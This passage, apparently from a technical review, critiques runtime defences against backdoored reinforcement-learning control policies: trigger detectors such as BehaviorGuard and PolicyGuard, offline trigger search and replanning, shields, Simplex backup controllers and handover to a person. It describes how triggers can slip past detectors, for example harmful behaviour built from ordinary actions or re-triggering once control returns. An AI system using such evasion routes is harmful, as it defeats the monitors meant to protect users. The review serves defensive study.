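It is less clear which policy's clean behaviour the averages should describe. Yu and colleagues say only that the averages come from clean executions. They argue that a backdoored policy drifts even without a trigger, because it must bias its probabilities so that the backdoor works. But if the defender records the downloaded policy itself, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ already include any permanent bias, so the bias can't show up as drift. Finding it requires recordings of a policy known to be clean, and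 a user who had such a policy might not need the suspect one.

### Why the detector must know the type of game

In single-agent games, a clean policy's drift scores lie close together and a backdoor spreads them out. Yu and colleagues found the opposite in competitive games, where opponents' changing behaviour spreads out a clean policy's scores and the backdoored policies had unusually concentrated scores. They attribute this concentration to the fixed strategy that the backdoor imposes. A narrow range of scores is therefore normal in Breakout but suspicious in a wrestling match, so the defender has to specify which type of game BehaviorGuard is monitoring. Driving does not fit either type well, because a car may be alone on the road one minute and competing for a lane the next.

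For contests, Yu and colleagues add a third measure, the average change in density from one step to the next. They tested it on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes per contest.

| Contest | AUROC without the third measure | AUROC with it | Recall at 1% false positives, without | Recall at 1% false positives, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.84 | 0.98 | 52% | 92% |
| Sumo, two-legged | 0.80 | 0.96 | 45% | 88% |
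| Run to Goal, four-legged | 0.82 | 0.97 | 50% | 90% |

The results are strong, but the detection score summarises a complete run, so they do not show how well BehaviorGuard would detect a trigger during a contest.

It is also hard to see how the flag for single steps works in the contests. It is triggered by high drift scores, but the backdoor makes the scores more uniform. The drift formula also requires a list of actions with probabilities, while these simulated bodies choose from a continuous range of movements. Yu and colleagues present the contests as their continuous-action test, but they list extending the correction of actions to continuous actions as future work.

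### Measuring unfamiliarity with a Gaussian process

PolicyGuard examines the observation and the action together, because an action that is common in one situation can be rare in another. For example, moving right is common when the ball is on the right but rare when it is on the left. The detector also works without the action probabilities, which a supplier may not reveal.

To measure unfamiliarity, PolicyGuard uses a Gaussian process, a method that estimates an unknown function from examples and also calculates how uncertain each estimate is. The calculation depends on a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are. PolicyGuard's kernel is

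$$k(h,h') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h-h'\rVert^2}{2\gamma^2}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the distance over which inputs count as similar. The kernel value is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart.

If there is one example $z$ and its value is known exactly, the variance of the estimate at $h$ is $1 - k(h,z)^2$. An input with a kernel value of 0.9 has a variance of 0.19, while an input with a kernel value of 0.1 has a variance of 0.99. With several examples, the variance becomes

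$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = 1 - \mathbf{k}^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}.$$

Here $\mathbf{k}$ lists the kernel values between $h$ and each example, and the matrix $K_{ZZ}$ contains those between each pair of examples. This matrix prevents double counting, since two nearly identical examples provide little more information than one.

Wang (2020) points out in *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Processes Regression* that the variance of a Gaussian process's prediction depends only on where the inputs lie, not on the values observed there. PolicyGuard uses this property. It trains a Gaussian process to predict an episode's final reward, but at run time it ignores the prediction and uses only the variance.

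Guo and Huang build the detector as follows:

1. They record 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps in a clean environment.
2. One neural network encodes each observation, and a second, recurrent network combines it with the action and all earlier steps. The result is a list of numbers $h_t$ that summarises the episode up to step $t$.
3. They train both networks and the Gaussian process together. Comparing each new step with up to four million recorded ones would take too long, so the model learns a much smaller set of reference points to represent them. Guo and Huang give their number as 600 in one place and 100 in the settings for Atari.
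4. At run time, they compute the variance of the current step. A high variance suggests a trigger.

Because the values at the reference points are themselves uncertain, the full formula has another term:

$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = 1 - \mathbf{k}^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\,\mathbf{k} + \mathbf{k}^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\,\Sigma\, K_{ZZ}^{-1}\,\mathbf{k},$$

where $\Sigma$ describes the remaining uncertainty.

On a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, four million steps take 22 hours, and no trigger may appear during that time.

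### Borrowing a future from recorded episodes

PolicyGuard's complete kernel compares whole episodes as well as single steps, but at run time the summary of an episode isn't available until the episode ends. Guo and Huang solve this with pseudo-trajectories. At step 10, for example, they take the ten steps that have happened and attach steps 11 to 200 from a recorded clean episode. They repeat this with many recorded episodes, compute the variance at step 10 for each, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. Accuracy dropped when they used fewer than 64 pseudo-trajectories.

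The borrowed steps probably add little information about the suspicious one. The recurrent network processes an episode in order, so nothing after step 10 can change $h_{10}$. The comparison of single steps is therefore the same for all pseudo-trajectories, and the borrowed future affects only the comparison of episodes. Early in a game, that comparison is based almost entirely on clean play. The recorded future also does not follow from the suspicious action, so the paddle may appear to jump across the screen where the two pieces meet. Such jumps happen with harmless actions too, and could make the scores noisier.

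### Results in seven games

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on three Atari games, where the triggers were pixel patches, and on four contests, where the triggers were an opponent's moves. The table compares PolicyGuard's AUROC for single steps with that of Guo and Huang's adaptations of SHINE and STRIP.

| Game | PolicyGuard | SHINE | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.857 | 0.811 | 0.879 |
| Breakout | 0.869 | 0.817 | 0.904 |
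| Space Invaders | 0.842 | 0.829 | 0.917 |
| **Average, Atari** | **0.856** | **0.819** | **0.900** |
| Run to Goal, four-legged | 0.766 | 0.781 | – |
| Run to Goal, two-legged | 0.895 | 0.789 | – |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.896 | 0.802 | – |
| Sumo | 0.881 | 0.816 | – |
| **Average, contests** | **0.859** | **0.796** | – |

PolicyGuard performed better than SHINE in six of the seven games, although SHINE had access to the complete episode. STRIP did best in all three Atari games. It worked well, at least with pixel patches, even though a control policy's output often stays the same when the screen is altered. But STRIP needs the action probabilities, and Guo and Huang could not apply it to an opponent's moves.

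The triggered test steps came from backdoored policies, and the harmless ones apparently came from benign policies. A detector could therefore achieve a high AUROC partly by recognising differences between policies that have nothing to do with the trigger. A further experiment makes this less likely. When Guo and Huang attached the backdoor to a clean policy as separate program code, which left normal behaviour exactly the same, the averages were slightly higher, at 0.868 and 0.878.

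The timing of the triggers is a more serious concern. The trigger had a 20% chance of appearing at each step, and the backdoor then stayed active until the game ended. The trigger therefore appeared at step 5 on average, and by step 10 in almost 90% of episodes. Because the test used only the first four steps after the trigger, nearly all triggered examples came from the opening of an episode. If the harmless examples came from the whole episode, PolicyGuard may have partly distinguished openings from later play. In Breakout, for instance, the wall is still almost complete at the start. Comparing triggered and harmless steps from the same stage of the game would show whether it did.

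### False alarms per second of play

PolicyGuard detected Q-Inception, a recent attack, with a recall of 79.6% and a false-positive rate of 9.7% in Breakout, and 75.3% and 10.1% in Pong. The number of false alarms per second depends on how often the policy makes a decision. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) explains that the console shows 60 frames a second and that policies usually repeat each action for four frames, which gives 15 decisions a second. PolicyGuard would therefore raise about 1.5 false alarms per second in both games. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), researchers also commonly repeat actions for five frames, which would give about 1.2.

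In a lay summary on the conference website, Guo and Huang state that PolicyGuard rarely raises false alarms. The results against Q-Inception do not support this.

A stricter threshold would reduce the number of false alarms, but it would also miss many more triggered steps. The AUROC makes it possible to estimate how many. It equals the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. In Breakout, this curve passes through the point (0.097, 0.796). Two straight lines that connect the point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) enclose an area of 0.850, only slightly less than the reported AUROC of 0.864. Assume that the curve flattens steadily as the false-positive rate rises, as it does for most sensible detectors. If the recall at a false-positive rate of 1% is $r$, the curve must then enclose at least

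$$0.850 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.097\,r - 0.01 \times 0.796).$$

This must not exceed 0.864, so $r$ can be at most about 38%. The same calculation for Pong gives a limit of 41%. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector would still raise a false alarm roughly every seven seconds and miss at least about 60% of triggered steps.

### A gap in the proof

Guo and Huang also offer a proof that triggered steps have a higher expected variance than harmless ones (Theorem 3.3). They assume that a triggered step is farther from its nearest reference point than a harmless step is from its own, and conclude that the triggered step is farther from every reference point. This does not follow, because the assumption concerns only the nearest point.

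There is a further error even if the triggered step really is farther from every reference point. All the kernel values in $\mathbf{k}$ are then smaller, and Guo and Huang infer from the positive definiteness of $K_{ZZ}^{-1}$ that $\mathbf{k}^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mathbf{k}$ is smaller too. But positive definiteness only ensures that this expression is positive whenever $\mathbf{k}$ is nonzero. Smaller entries in $\mathbf{k}$ need not give a smaller result, because $K_{ZZ}^{-1}$ can have negative entries.

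Two reference points with a mutual kernel value of 0.9 are enough for a counterexample. For them,

$$K_{ZZ}^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Step | Kernel values | Distance to the nearest reference point | $\mathbf{k}^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mathbf{k}$ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.46 $\gamma$ | 0.853 | 0.147 |
| Triggered | (0.85, 0.6) | 0.57 $\gamma$ | 0.866 | 0.134 |

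The triggered step is farther from both reference points than the harmless step, yet its variance is lower. These distances are geometrically possible, since the points fit in a plane. The triggered step lies almost on the line through the two reference points, so the model can extend the trend between them. The harmless step lies to the side, where the reference points constrain the function less.

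The term with $\Sigma$ does not repair the proof. It is zero if the values at the model's reference points are known exactly, and Guo and Huang do not show that it is large enough in other cases.

Their conclusion does hold if triggered steps are far enough from all reference points, because the kernel values are then close to zero and the variance is close to 1. Whether triggered steps are that far away depends on the encoder.

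Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) give some reason for doubt in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They studied image classifiers that also combine a neural encoder with a Gaussian process and learned reference points. They found that training without a constraint can give unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, which they call feature collapse. One unconstrained model had an AUROC of 0.498 at recognising unfamiliar pictures, no better than chance, and another reached 0.876. With an encoder designed to approximately preserve distances, the figures rose to 0.959 and 0.958. The constrained models also used a different network architecture, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement.

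The encoders that Guo and Huang describe have no such constraint. In their plots, triggered steps lie well apart from the reference points, so the features did not collapse completely in those tests. Another trigger might still produce features that resemble normal play. The constraint would be worth testing in PolicyGuard, especially since van Amersfoort and colleagues' method ran only 3% slower than an ordinary classifier.

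Guo and Huang also rely on a theorem from *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019). The theorem gives an upper bound on the variance at a point, and this bound approaches zero as the number of nearby examples grows. This helps explain why familiar steps have low scores, but the theorem gives no lower bound for triggered steps. It also applies to a Gaussian process that keeps every example. PolicyGuard has a fixed number of reference points, so recording more episodes does not necessarily bring its variance to zero.

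The measured AUROCs do not depend on any of these proofs, but we lack a reason to expect similar results with untested triggers.

### When every harmful action looks normal

Both detectors were tested mainly on backdoors that make a policy fail obviously. In the contests, for example, Guo and Huang's backdoored policies were designed to lose immediately. A more careful attacker could choose harmful behaviour made up entirely of ordinary actions.

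*TMT* (2026) discusses this problem for robot policies that follow written instructions. A trigger may make a robot pursue a different object or goal from the one the user asked for, while each movement remains plausible. If the robot picks up the wrong bottle with a normal grasp, BehaviorGuard's drift score may stay low. PolicyGuard could detect the mistake only if its observations included the instruction and its encoder had learned to connect it with the object.

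An unfamiliar task can change a robot's behaviour without any trigger, as *TMT* points out. A detector with a low threshold for unusual behaviour would therefore flag legitimate work, and raising the threshold would make it miss an attack that has the robot pick up the wrong bottle.

### How long the checks take

Yu and colleagues timed four defences on Atari games with a powerful graphics card. After any preparation, each policy played 1,000 episodes of at most 2,000 steps. They do not report the average episode length, so the table shows the time per step under two assumptions about that length. "Projection" is the filter from Bharti and colleagues.

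| Defence | Preparation | 1,000 episodes | Time per step if episodes average 2,000 steps | Time per step if episodes average 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.75 min | 0.41 ms | 4.1 ms |
| BIRD | 1.33 h | 13.76 min | 0.41 ms | 4.1 ms |
| SHINE | 6.75 h | 13.60 min | 0.41 ms | 4.1 ms |
| Projection | 0.93 h | 1.29 h | 2.3 ms | 23 ms |
| BehaviorGuard | 18.81 min | 16.22 min | 0.49 ms | 4.9 ms |

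BIRD and SHINE repair the policy offline, so they add nothing at run time. SHINE's measured time is 1% shorter than the undefended policy's, which gives an idea of the measurement error. BehaviorGuard adds between 0.07 and 0.74 ms per step. On the same graphics card, this would easily fit into a humanoid robot's 20 ms control period, but it would fit into a plasma controller's 0.25 ms step only under the assumption that gives the lower figure. The projection adds between 1.9 and 19 ms.

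The more favourable assumption, that episodes average 2,000 steps, is probably closer to the truth. Under that assumption, the projection adds 1.9 ms. The graphics card that Yu and colleagues used can read roughly 1,800 GB per second, so reading the 3.2 GB projection matrix once takes about 1.8 ms, which is close to that figure.

The set-up also makes it more likely that the projection scored poorly in their performance tests because it had too few clean observations. For the timing comparison, they prepared it with only ten episodes, or at most 20,000 observations, slightly fewer than Vyas needed before the filter began to work. They may have used the same sample for the performance tests.

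These figures are averages, so they do not rule out missed deadlines. An average increase of 0.07 ms could mean that one step in 1,000 takes 70 ms longer, which would overrun a 20 ms control period.

The averages also include the time taken to run the game. According to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the standard Atari simulator could produce up to 6,000 frames a second, or four frames in 0.67 ms. This is longer than the 0.41 ms per step that the undefended policy and the game together would need if episodes averaged 2,000 steps. Yu and colleagues may have had a faster computer or run several games at once. If they ran eight games in parallel, each step could take up to eight times as long as the average. A defender needs to know how long one step of one game takes, because a robot has to act without waiting for a batch to form.

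Guo and Huang report PolicyGuard's speed only relative to other methods. It was slightly slower than STRIP and about 9% faster than SHINE, but without a time in milliseconds, we can't tell whether it meets a given deadline. The pseudo-trajectories may be slow to process. At the start of a 200-step episode, the recurrent network has to process 199 borrowed steps for each of at least 64 pseudo-trajectories. A computer can process the trajectories in parallel, but it has to process the steps within each one in order. If each step took 0.05 ms, this part alone would take about 10 ms.

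BehaviorGuard can intervene only once it has flagged five steps in a row, which is at least four steps after the first flag. At 15 decisions a second, that wait is 267 ms, or between 360 and 3,600 times the computing time that BehaviorGuard adds to a step, so faster hardware would hardly bring the alarm forward.

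## What can be done once a trigger is detected?

Detecting a trigger early and correctly helps only if the system then takes a better action than the one the policy chose. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) fed a simulated car faulty commands that made it skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run short of fuel. One of their monitors had a detection rate of 41% and switched the car to a cautious fallback about 30 times per drive. The car still completed only 44% of its missions, the same share as without a monitor, because the monitor often intervened after the mission was already in trouble.

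Stopping the machine is the most obvious response, but it can be dangerous. A car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a collision, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. For machines that cannot stop safely, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) suggests a movement that they can safely repeat, such as flying in circles or staying in a safe orbit.

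### Replacing the action with a recorded one

BehaviorGuard, which flags unusual action probabilities, responds with an action from a list. For each time step of an episode, the list contains the action that was most common at that moment in clean runs. If $a_t$ is the policy's action and $a^{\text{ref}}$ is the list of $T$ recorded actions, the system executes

$$\tilde a_t = \begin{cases} a^{\text{ref}}_{t \bmod T} & \text{if the last five steps all have a flag and } u < p,\\ a_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

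Here $u$ is a new random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and Yu and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5. The expression $t \bmod T$ means the list starts again when it runs out.

Suppose a trigger appears at step 101 and the detector flags every triggered step but no earlier ones. The harmful actions at steps 101 to 104 go through unchanged. From step 105, each harmful action has a 50% chance of going through. Kiourti and colleagues' backdoored Breakout policy took 24 steps on average to lose a life. In an attack of that length, the system would execute about 14 harmful actions.

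According to Guo and Huang, backdoored Atari policies failed only after at least seven harmful actions in a row. The first four are certain, and the next three all go through with probability $0.5^3$, so one attack in eight reaches seven immediately. If the trigger stays on the screen, a run of seven occurs after 228 steps on average, or about 15 seconds at 15 decisions a second.

This calculation assumes a perfect detector. If the detector misses one step, replacement stops until it has flagged five more steps in a row. If it flagged each triggered step with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, the last five steps would all be flagged only 33% of the time, and the system would replace about 16% of the harmful actions.

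The measured results are much better than you would expect from these figures. The table shows average scores in Atari games and win rates in the other environments, each over 1,000 episodes. QMIX and COMA are methods for training teams of cooperating policies.

| Task | No trigger, no defence | No trigger, BehaviorGuard | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 465 | 33 | 518 |
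| Space Invaders | 722 | 775 | 114 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 1,673 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 18.5 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 51.0% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Sumo, two-legged | 33.0% | 33.3% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Run to Goal, four-legged | 49.9% | 49.4% | 18.8% | 49.7% |
| Team trained with QMIX | 99.1% | 98.5% | 21.9% | 96.9% |
| Team trained with COMA | 95.1% | 95.3% | 35.7% | 94.2% |

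BehaviorGuard restored almost all of the lost performance in every task and hardly affected normal play. Larger trigger patches made little difference in Breakout, but in Space Invaders the defended score fell from 783 with a 3×3 patch to 652 with a 5×5 patch. The defence also worked when the trigger made the policy act at random, raising the Breakout score from 213 to 495.

### Why does an action that ignores the situation work?

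The recorded action depends only on the time step, not on where the ball is. It may still be correct because Atari games can repeat themselves. The original simulator has no randomness, so a policy that always takes its most likely action plays the same game each time from the same start, and the time step determines where the ball is. But this stops being true once a few harmful actions have changed the game. The scores of normal Breakout games also had a standard deviation of 125, which suggests that the games differed even without a trigger.

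The length of the attacks may explain more. A paddle controlled by the attacker half the time and by a fixed schedule the other half cannot track a ball for long. A score of 518 therefore suggests that the trigger was on the screen for only part of the game and that the policy chose most of its actions normally. Yu and colleagues do not report how often the trigger appeared, so it is unclear how well the defence would work if the trigger were always present.

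It is also odd that the Breakout score was higher with the trigger than without it, with BehaviorGuard active in both cases. The 53-point difference is about ten times the sampling error, if the reported standard deviations describe variation between episodes. Yu and colleagues attribute such gains to "regularization effects" but do not test this explanation.

Yu and colleagues found that raising $p$ above 0.5 brought little further improvement, which raises further doubt about the recorded actions. If they were good substitutes, replacing every harmful action after the fourth should be clearly better than replacing half of them. Testing random replacement actions would show whether the recording matters at all, or whether interrupting the attacker's sequence is enough.

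In a contest, a fixed timetable is even harder to justify, because a body's posture depends on what the opponent has just done. It is also unclear which actions BehaviorGuard executed in the contests, since its correction does not yet extend to continuous actions. The quality of detection clearly mattered, though. Without the third detection measure, the win rate with the trigger in You Shall Not Pass was only 34.0%, compared with 50.2% for the full method in the same experiment.

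Replaying a recorded action could suit an industrial arm that repeats the same cycle. On a walking robot, the action recorded for step 500 might shift its weight onto a foot that is now in the air, and a car might repeat a turn recorded on a different road. For such machines, the defender could instead find the most similar clean observation and use the action recorded for it. A trigger made of a small patch of pixels would hardly affect the similarity, but an in-distribution trigger might.

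### Searching for triggers in advance

*Plan2Cleanse* describes a way to compute a replacement action for the current situation. Before deployment, the defender uses a simulator to search for opponent moves that make the policy fail. During operation, the defence checks whether the opponent is making one of these moves and, if so, simulates alternative responses.

The offline search builds a tree. Each node is a state of the game, and each branch is an action the opponent could take there. The search repeats the following steps:

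1. Follow the tree to a state, choose an opponent's action and let the policy respond in the simulator.
2. Continue to a fixed depth, which is 10 steps for two-legged bodies and 60 for four-legged ones. The score is the policy's reward with the sign reversed, so a large loss for the policy gives a high score.
3. Pass the score back to the earlier actions that led there, using
$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t) = r_t^{(-)} + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} \hat Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),$$
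where $r_t^{(-)}$ is the reversed reward. Each action is thus worth as much as the most harmful continuation found so far.

The opponent's actions are continuous, so the search cannot try them all. It picks each new action either at random from the whole range or from the region around the most harmful action so far. This region, called a Voronoi cell, contains every point closer to that action than to any other action tried. If the search has tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.5 did the most harm, the next action from that region lies between 0.35 and 0.7. The cells shrink as the search tries more actions, so it examines promising regions more closely.

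Finally, the defender replays the most harmful sequences and, much as in PolicyCleanse, accepts those that cause a fall or an unusually large loss of reward.

The experimenters repeated the search from 500 random starting points, with up to 1,000 episodes each. It found a trigger in 99.7% of cases for two-legged bodies (Humanoid) and 94.6% for four-legged ones (Ant), compared with about 60% for PolicyCleanse on both. For two-legged bodies, it needed an average of 46 simulated steps to find a trigger, while PolicyCleanse needed 765. It found no triggers in clean policies.

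### Replanning when a known trigger appears

The search produces a tree of dangerous states and regions of opponent actions. It also marks several states before each failure as dangerous, so the defence can respond before the trigger sequence is complete. At each time step, a quick geometric check determines whether the opponent's current action lies in a dangerous region. If it does not, the defence leaves the policy's action unchanged.

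Once a trigger is detected, the planner simulates many short futures from the current state. The first uses the policy's own actions. In the others, the planner adds a little random noise to the policy's actions for the first few steps, then lets the policy continue alone. It adds up the discounted rewards in each future and executes the first action of the one with the highest total. Because the policy's original action is among the candidates, the planner never chooses an action with a lower simulated return than that one.

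With the trigger present, a defence that looks ahead in a simulator raised the win rate of two-legged bodies from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse and 47.0% for the clean policy. Because the defence beat the clean policy, part of the gain probably comes from looking ahead, which might help any policy. Testing a clean policy with the same planner would show how much of the gain comes from planning and how much from removing the backdoor.

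In the four-legged race, replanning reached only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for PolicyCleanse. *Plan2Cleanse* attributes this to triggers whose effects are more subtle and spread out. The planner's short horizon and small search noise may also contribute. It looks only about four steps ahead, so it does not account for harm that reduces the reward later. Its candidate actions stay close to the backdoored policy's own action, because the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the policy applies a torque of −0.8 where 0.6 is needed, the right value is 14 standard deviations away, and the planner will practically never try it. Replanning can therefore steer a policy away from a trigger that is just beginning more easily than it can correct a policy whose trigger has already taken effect.

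Each correction in these races takes about 2,000 simulated steps (500 futures of four steps each). To finish within a 20 ms control period, a computer would have to simulate 100,000 steps a second and run the policy at each one. Processing the 500 futures in parallel would help a lot, but the paper doesn't report how long a correction takes in the races. In the radio-network simulator, a correction needs only 50 simulated steps and took 26.1 ± 6.9 ms on a desktop computer. The data rate recovered to more than 11.5 GB/s, close to the clean policy's 12.1 GB/s.

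The planner also needs the current state of the system and a prediction of what the opponent will do next. Both are available in a simulated race, but a robot would have to estimate them from its sensors.

### A trigger missed offline gets no response online

The replanner starts only when the opponent's action lies in a region that the offline search has marked. If the search misses a trigger, the replanner does not start, and the policy carries out the harmful actions as if there were no defence. The success rate of the search therefore limits the protection that replanning can offer.

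This limit hardly matters for the two-legged bodies, but it does for backdoors that rarely respond to their trigger. In the radio network, the search found a trigger for these backdoors in 73.5% of cases, compared with 12.1% for PolicyCleanse, but found nothing in the rest. *Plan2Cleanse* recommends repeating the search with different random starting points, which helps unless the trigger lies in a part of the game that the search hardly ever reaches.

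Finding a trigger does not guarantee that the marked region contains the real one. For two-legged bodies, the sequences the search found were at an average distance of 2.5 from the real trigger sequence, compared with 3.7 for harmless sequences. They were clearly related to the real trigger but not identical to it, so an attack could still fall outside the regions drawn around them.

The Atari version of the method divides the screen into 49 cells, fills in one cell at a time to match its surroundings, and records whether the policy's action changes. If filling in a particular cell repeatedly changes the action, that cell probably contains a trigger patch. In the tests, 10% of the screens already contained the trigger. A defender with only clean screens could not locate it, so this version, like SHINE, works only after an attack has occurred.

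When the search finds the right cell, the results are good. In *Plan2Cleanse*, the score with the trigger rose from 0.03 to 0.95 in Pong and from 16.3 to 20.5 in Breakout, where the clean score was 22.9. Performance without the trigger did not change, because the planner never started.

A defender could avoid relying on the offline search by replanning at every step, or whenever a detector such as PolicyGuard raises an alarm. Replanning at every step would multiply the computation required, while using a detector would bring back its false alarms and missed triggers.

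### Shields: checking the action instead of looking for the trigger

Another approach is to run a separate program that checks, before the system executes an action, whether the action could lead to a forbidden state. Engineers developed this approach for controllers they cannot fully trust, whatever the reason. The check needs no information about triggers, so a defender can use it without a backdoor detector.

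*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls such a program a shield. Building one requires a list of rules and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. The designer uses these to construct a game in which the controller chooses actions and the environment chooses the worst response the model permits. An algorithm then finds every state from which the controller can keep to the rules forever. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

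One example is a shield for a 100-litre hot-water tank, which must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, so opening it can add up to 6 litres before the controller may close it again. From 93 litres the level would stay below 100, but from 94 it could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain before the valve may open again.

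Suppose a trigger makes a backdoored policy open the valve at 97 litres. The shield keeps the valve closed, whether the trigger is a patch of pixels, a sequence of events or a type nobody has thought of. It blocks even the first harmful action, whereas BehaviorGuard lets at least four through.

A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the policy has chosen. The second method works with a finished policy, so it suits one that a user has downloaded. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the policy as a black box and intervening only when a violation would otherwise be certain.

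The guarantee holds only if the model and the measurements are accurate. If a pipe delivers 3 litres a second instead of the 2 that the model assumes, the tank can overflow despite the shield. It can also overflow if the attacker falsifies the water level that the shield reads. The shield therefore needs sensors that the attacker cannot reach, or at least an independent way to check them.

### Switching to a backup controller

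For machines with continuous movements, engineers often combine the unverified controller with a simpler backup and a monitor that switches between them. This is known as runtime assurance. In its most common form, the Simplex architecture, the monitor predicts the next state $x'$ that would follow from the policy's action $u_{\text{des}}$. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as

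$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } x' \in C_S,\\ u_b & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $u_b$ is the backup controller's action and $C_S$ is the set of safe states.

The safe set contains only states from which the backup controller can still avoid harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but its state is outside the safe set because no controller can prevent the crash.

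A car that can brake at 8 m/s² can stop before an obstacle only if its distance $d$ from the obstacle and its speed $v$ satisfy $d \ge v^2/16$. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), it needs 56.25 metres. Suppose the car is 57 metres away and a backdoored policy commands it to accelerate at 3 m/s² for the next 20 ms. The car would then be 56.40 metres away but need 56.48 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the action and applies the brakes. If the car were 60 metres away, the monitor would allow the same action.

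This rule meets the earlier requirement to act before the point of no recovery, because that point defines the boundary of the safe set. There is no detection delay to subtract. A real system also needs a margin for slow brakes, sensor errors and the time until the next check.

Calculating the safe set in advance makes the check fast, but can be impossible for machines with many joints. The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends in a safe state. According to Hobbs and colleagues, simulation handles complex machines and changing surroundings better, but the forecast becomes less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer.

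The backup must itself be trustworthy. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an industry standard for drones, requires evidence of rigorous development for the backup, the monitor, the switch and the component that checks incoming data. It requires no such evidence for the controller they supervise, and it lists machine learning as one possible source of that controller's complexity. The protection covers only situations that the monitor can recognise and from which a backup can recover.

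These conditions are hard to meet for a humanoid robot, whose best available fallback may be another neural network. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. They used neural networks to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. This approach could let a defender use a learned fallback without first proving that it has no backdoor, if the checks cover the harm in question.

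### Harms that a safety check misses

A shield or backup controller enforces only the rules someone has written down. In the water-tank example, the policy is meant to save energy. A backdoor could keep the water at the level where heating uses the most energy, and the shield would allow every action because the tank neither overflows nor runs dry. A robot that grasps the wrong bottle without hitting anything would also pass a collision check.

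Tsai and Hariri measured this gap in their driving simulator. The faults they studied were not backdoors, but a backdoored planner could issue the same commands. They tested each monitor on 108 drives.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Detection rate for mission faults | Restricted-area violations | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | – |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 12.2 ms |
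| Current state of the mission | 44% | 41% | 29% | 0.003 ms |
| Predicted driving safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% | 0.08 ms |

The Simplex monitor, which checked for collisions and road departures, detected none of the mission faults. The most successful monitor also predicted whether the car could still reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish with the remaining fuel. It rejected any command that would make this impossible. The prediction took less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the broader check added little delay in this simple simulator.

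More than a quarter of the missions still failed. The fallback kept the car in its lane and slowed it down, which is safe but does not get it to a checkpoint. The broader check also worked only because the designers could specify the mission precisely. A restricted area is easy to define, but it is much harder to write a rule that covers everything a household robot should not do.

### Handing control to a person

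A person can recognise harm that no rule describes, and the ASTM standard allows a human to serve as the backup. But people may react too late or not at all.

Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Neither an audible cockpit warning nor the instructor's repeated radio calls had any effect. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

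In this case a person was flying and the machine was the backup. Vyas and colleagues propose the reverse, with a driver taking over from a backdoored policy. A distracted or sleeping driver would be as useless a backup as the unconscious pilot. Handing control to a person therefore suits harms that develop slowly, such as a delivery robot heading to the wrong address.

The defender must also decide when the policy may take control again. Some runtime-assurance systems return control as soon as the machine is back in a safe state, while others wait for a separate release condition. The ASTM standard allows the monitor to return control once the supervised controller's behaviour has become acceptable. This is reasonable for an ordinary software fault, but a backdoored policy behaves acceptably whenever the trigger is absent, so good behaviour after an alarm is no evidence that the danger has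 passed. If control returns automatically, an attacker who can show the trigger again gets another chance to cause harm. If a backdoor is suspected, it is safer to leave the backup in control until a person has found out what caused the alarm.

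## Do the defences hold against new triggers and attackers who know them?

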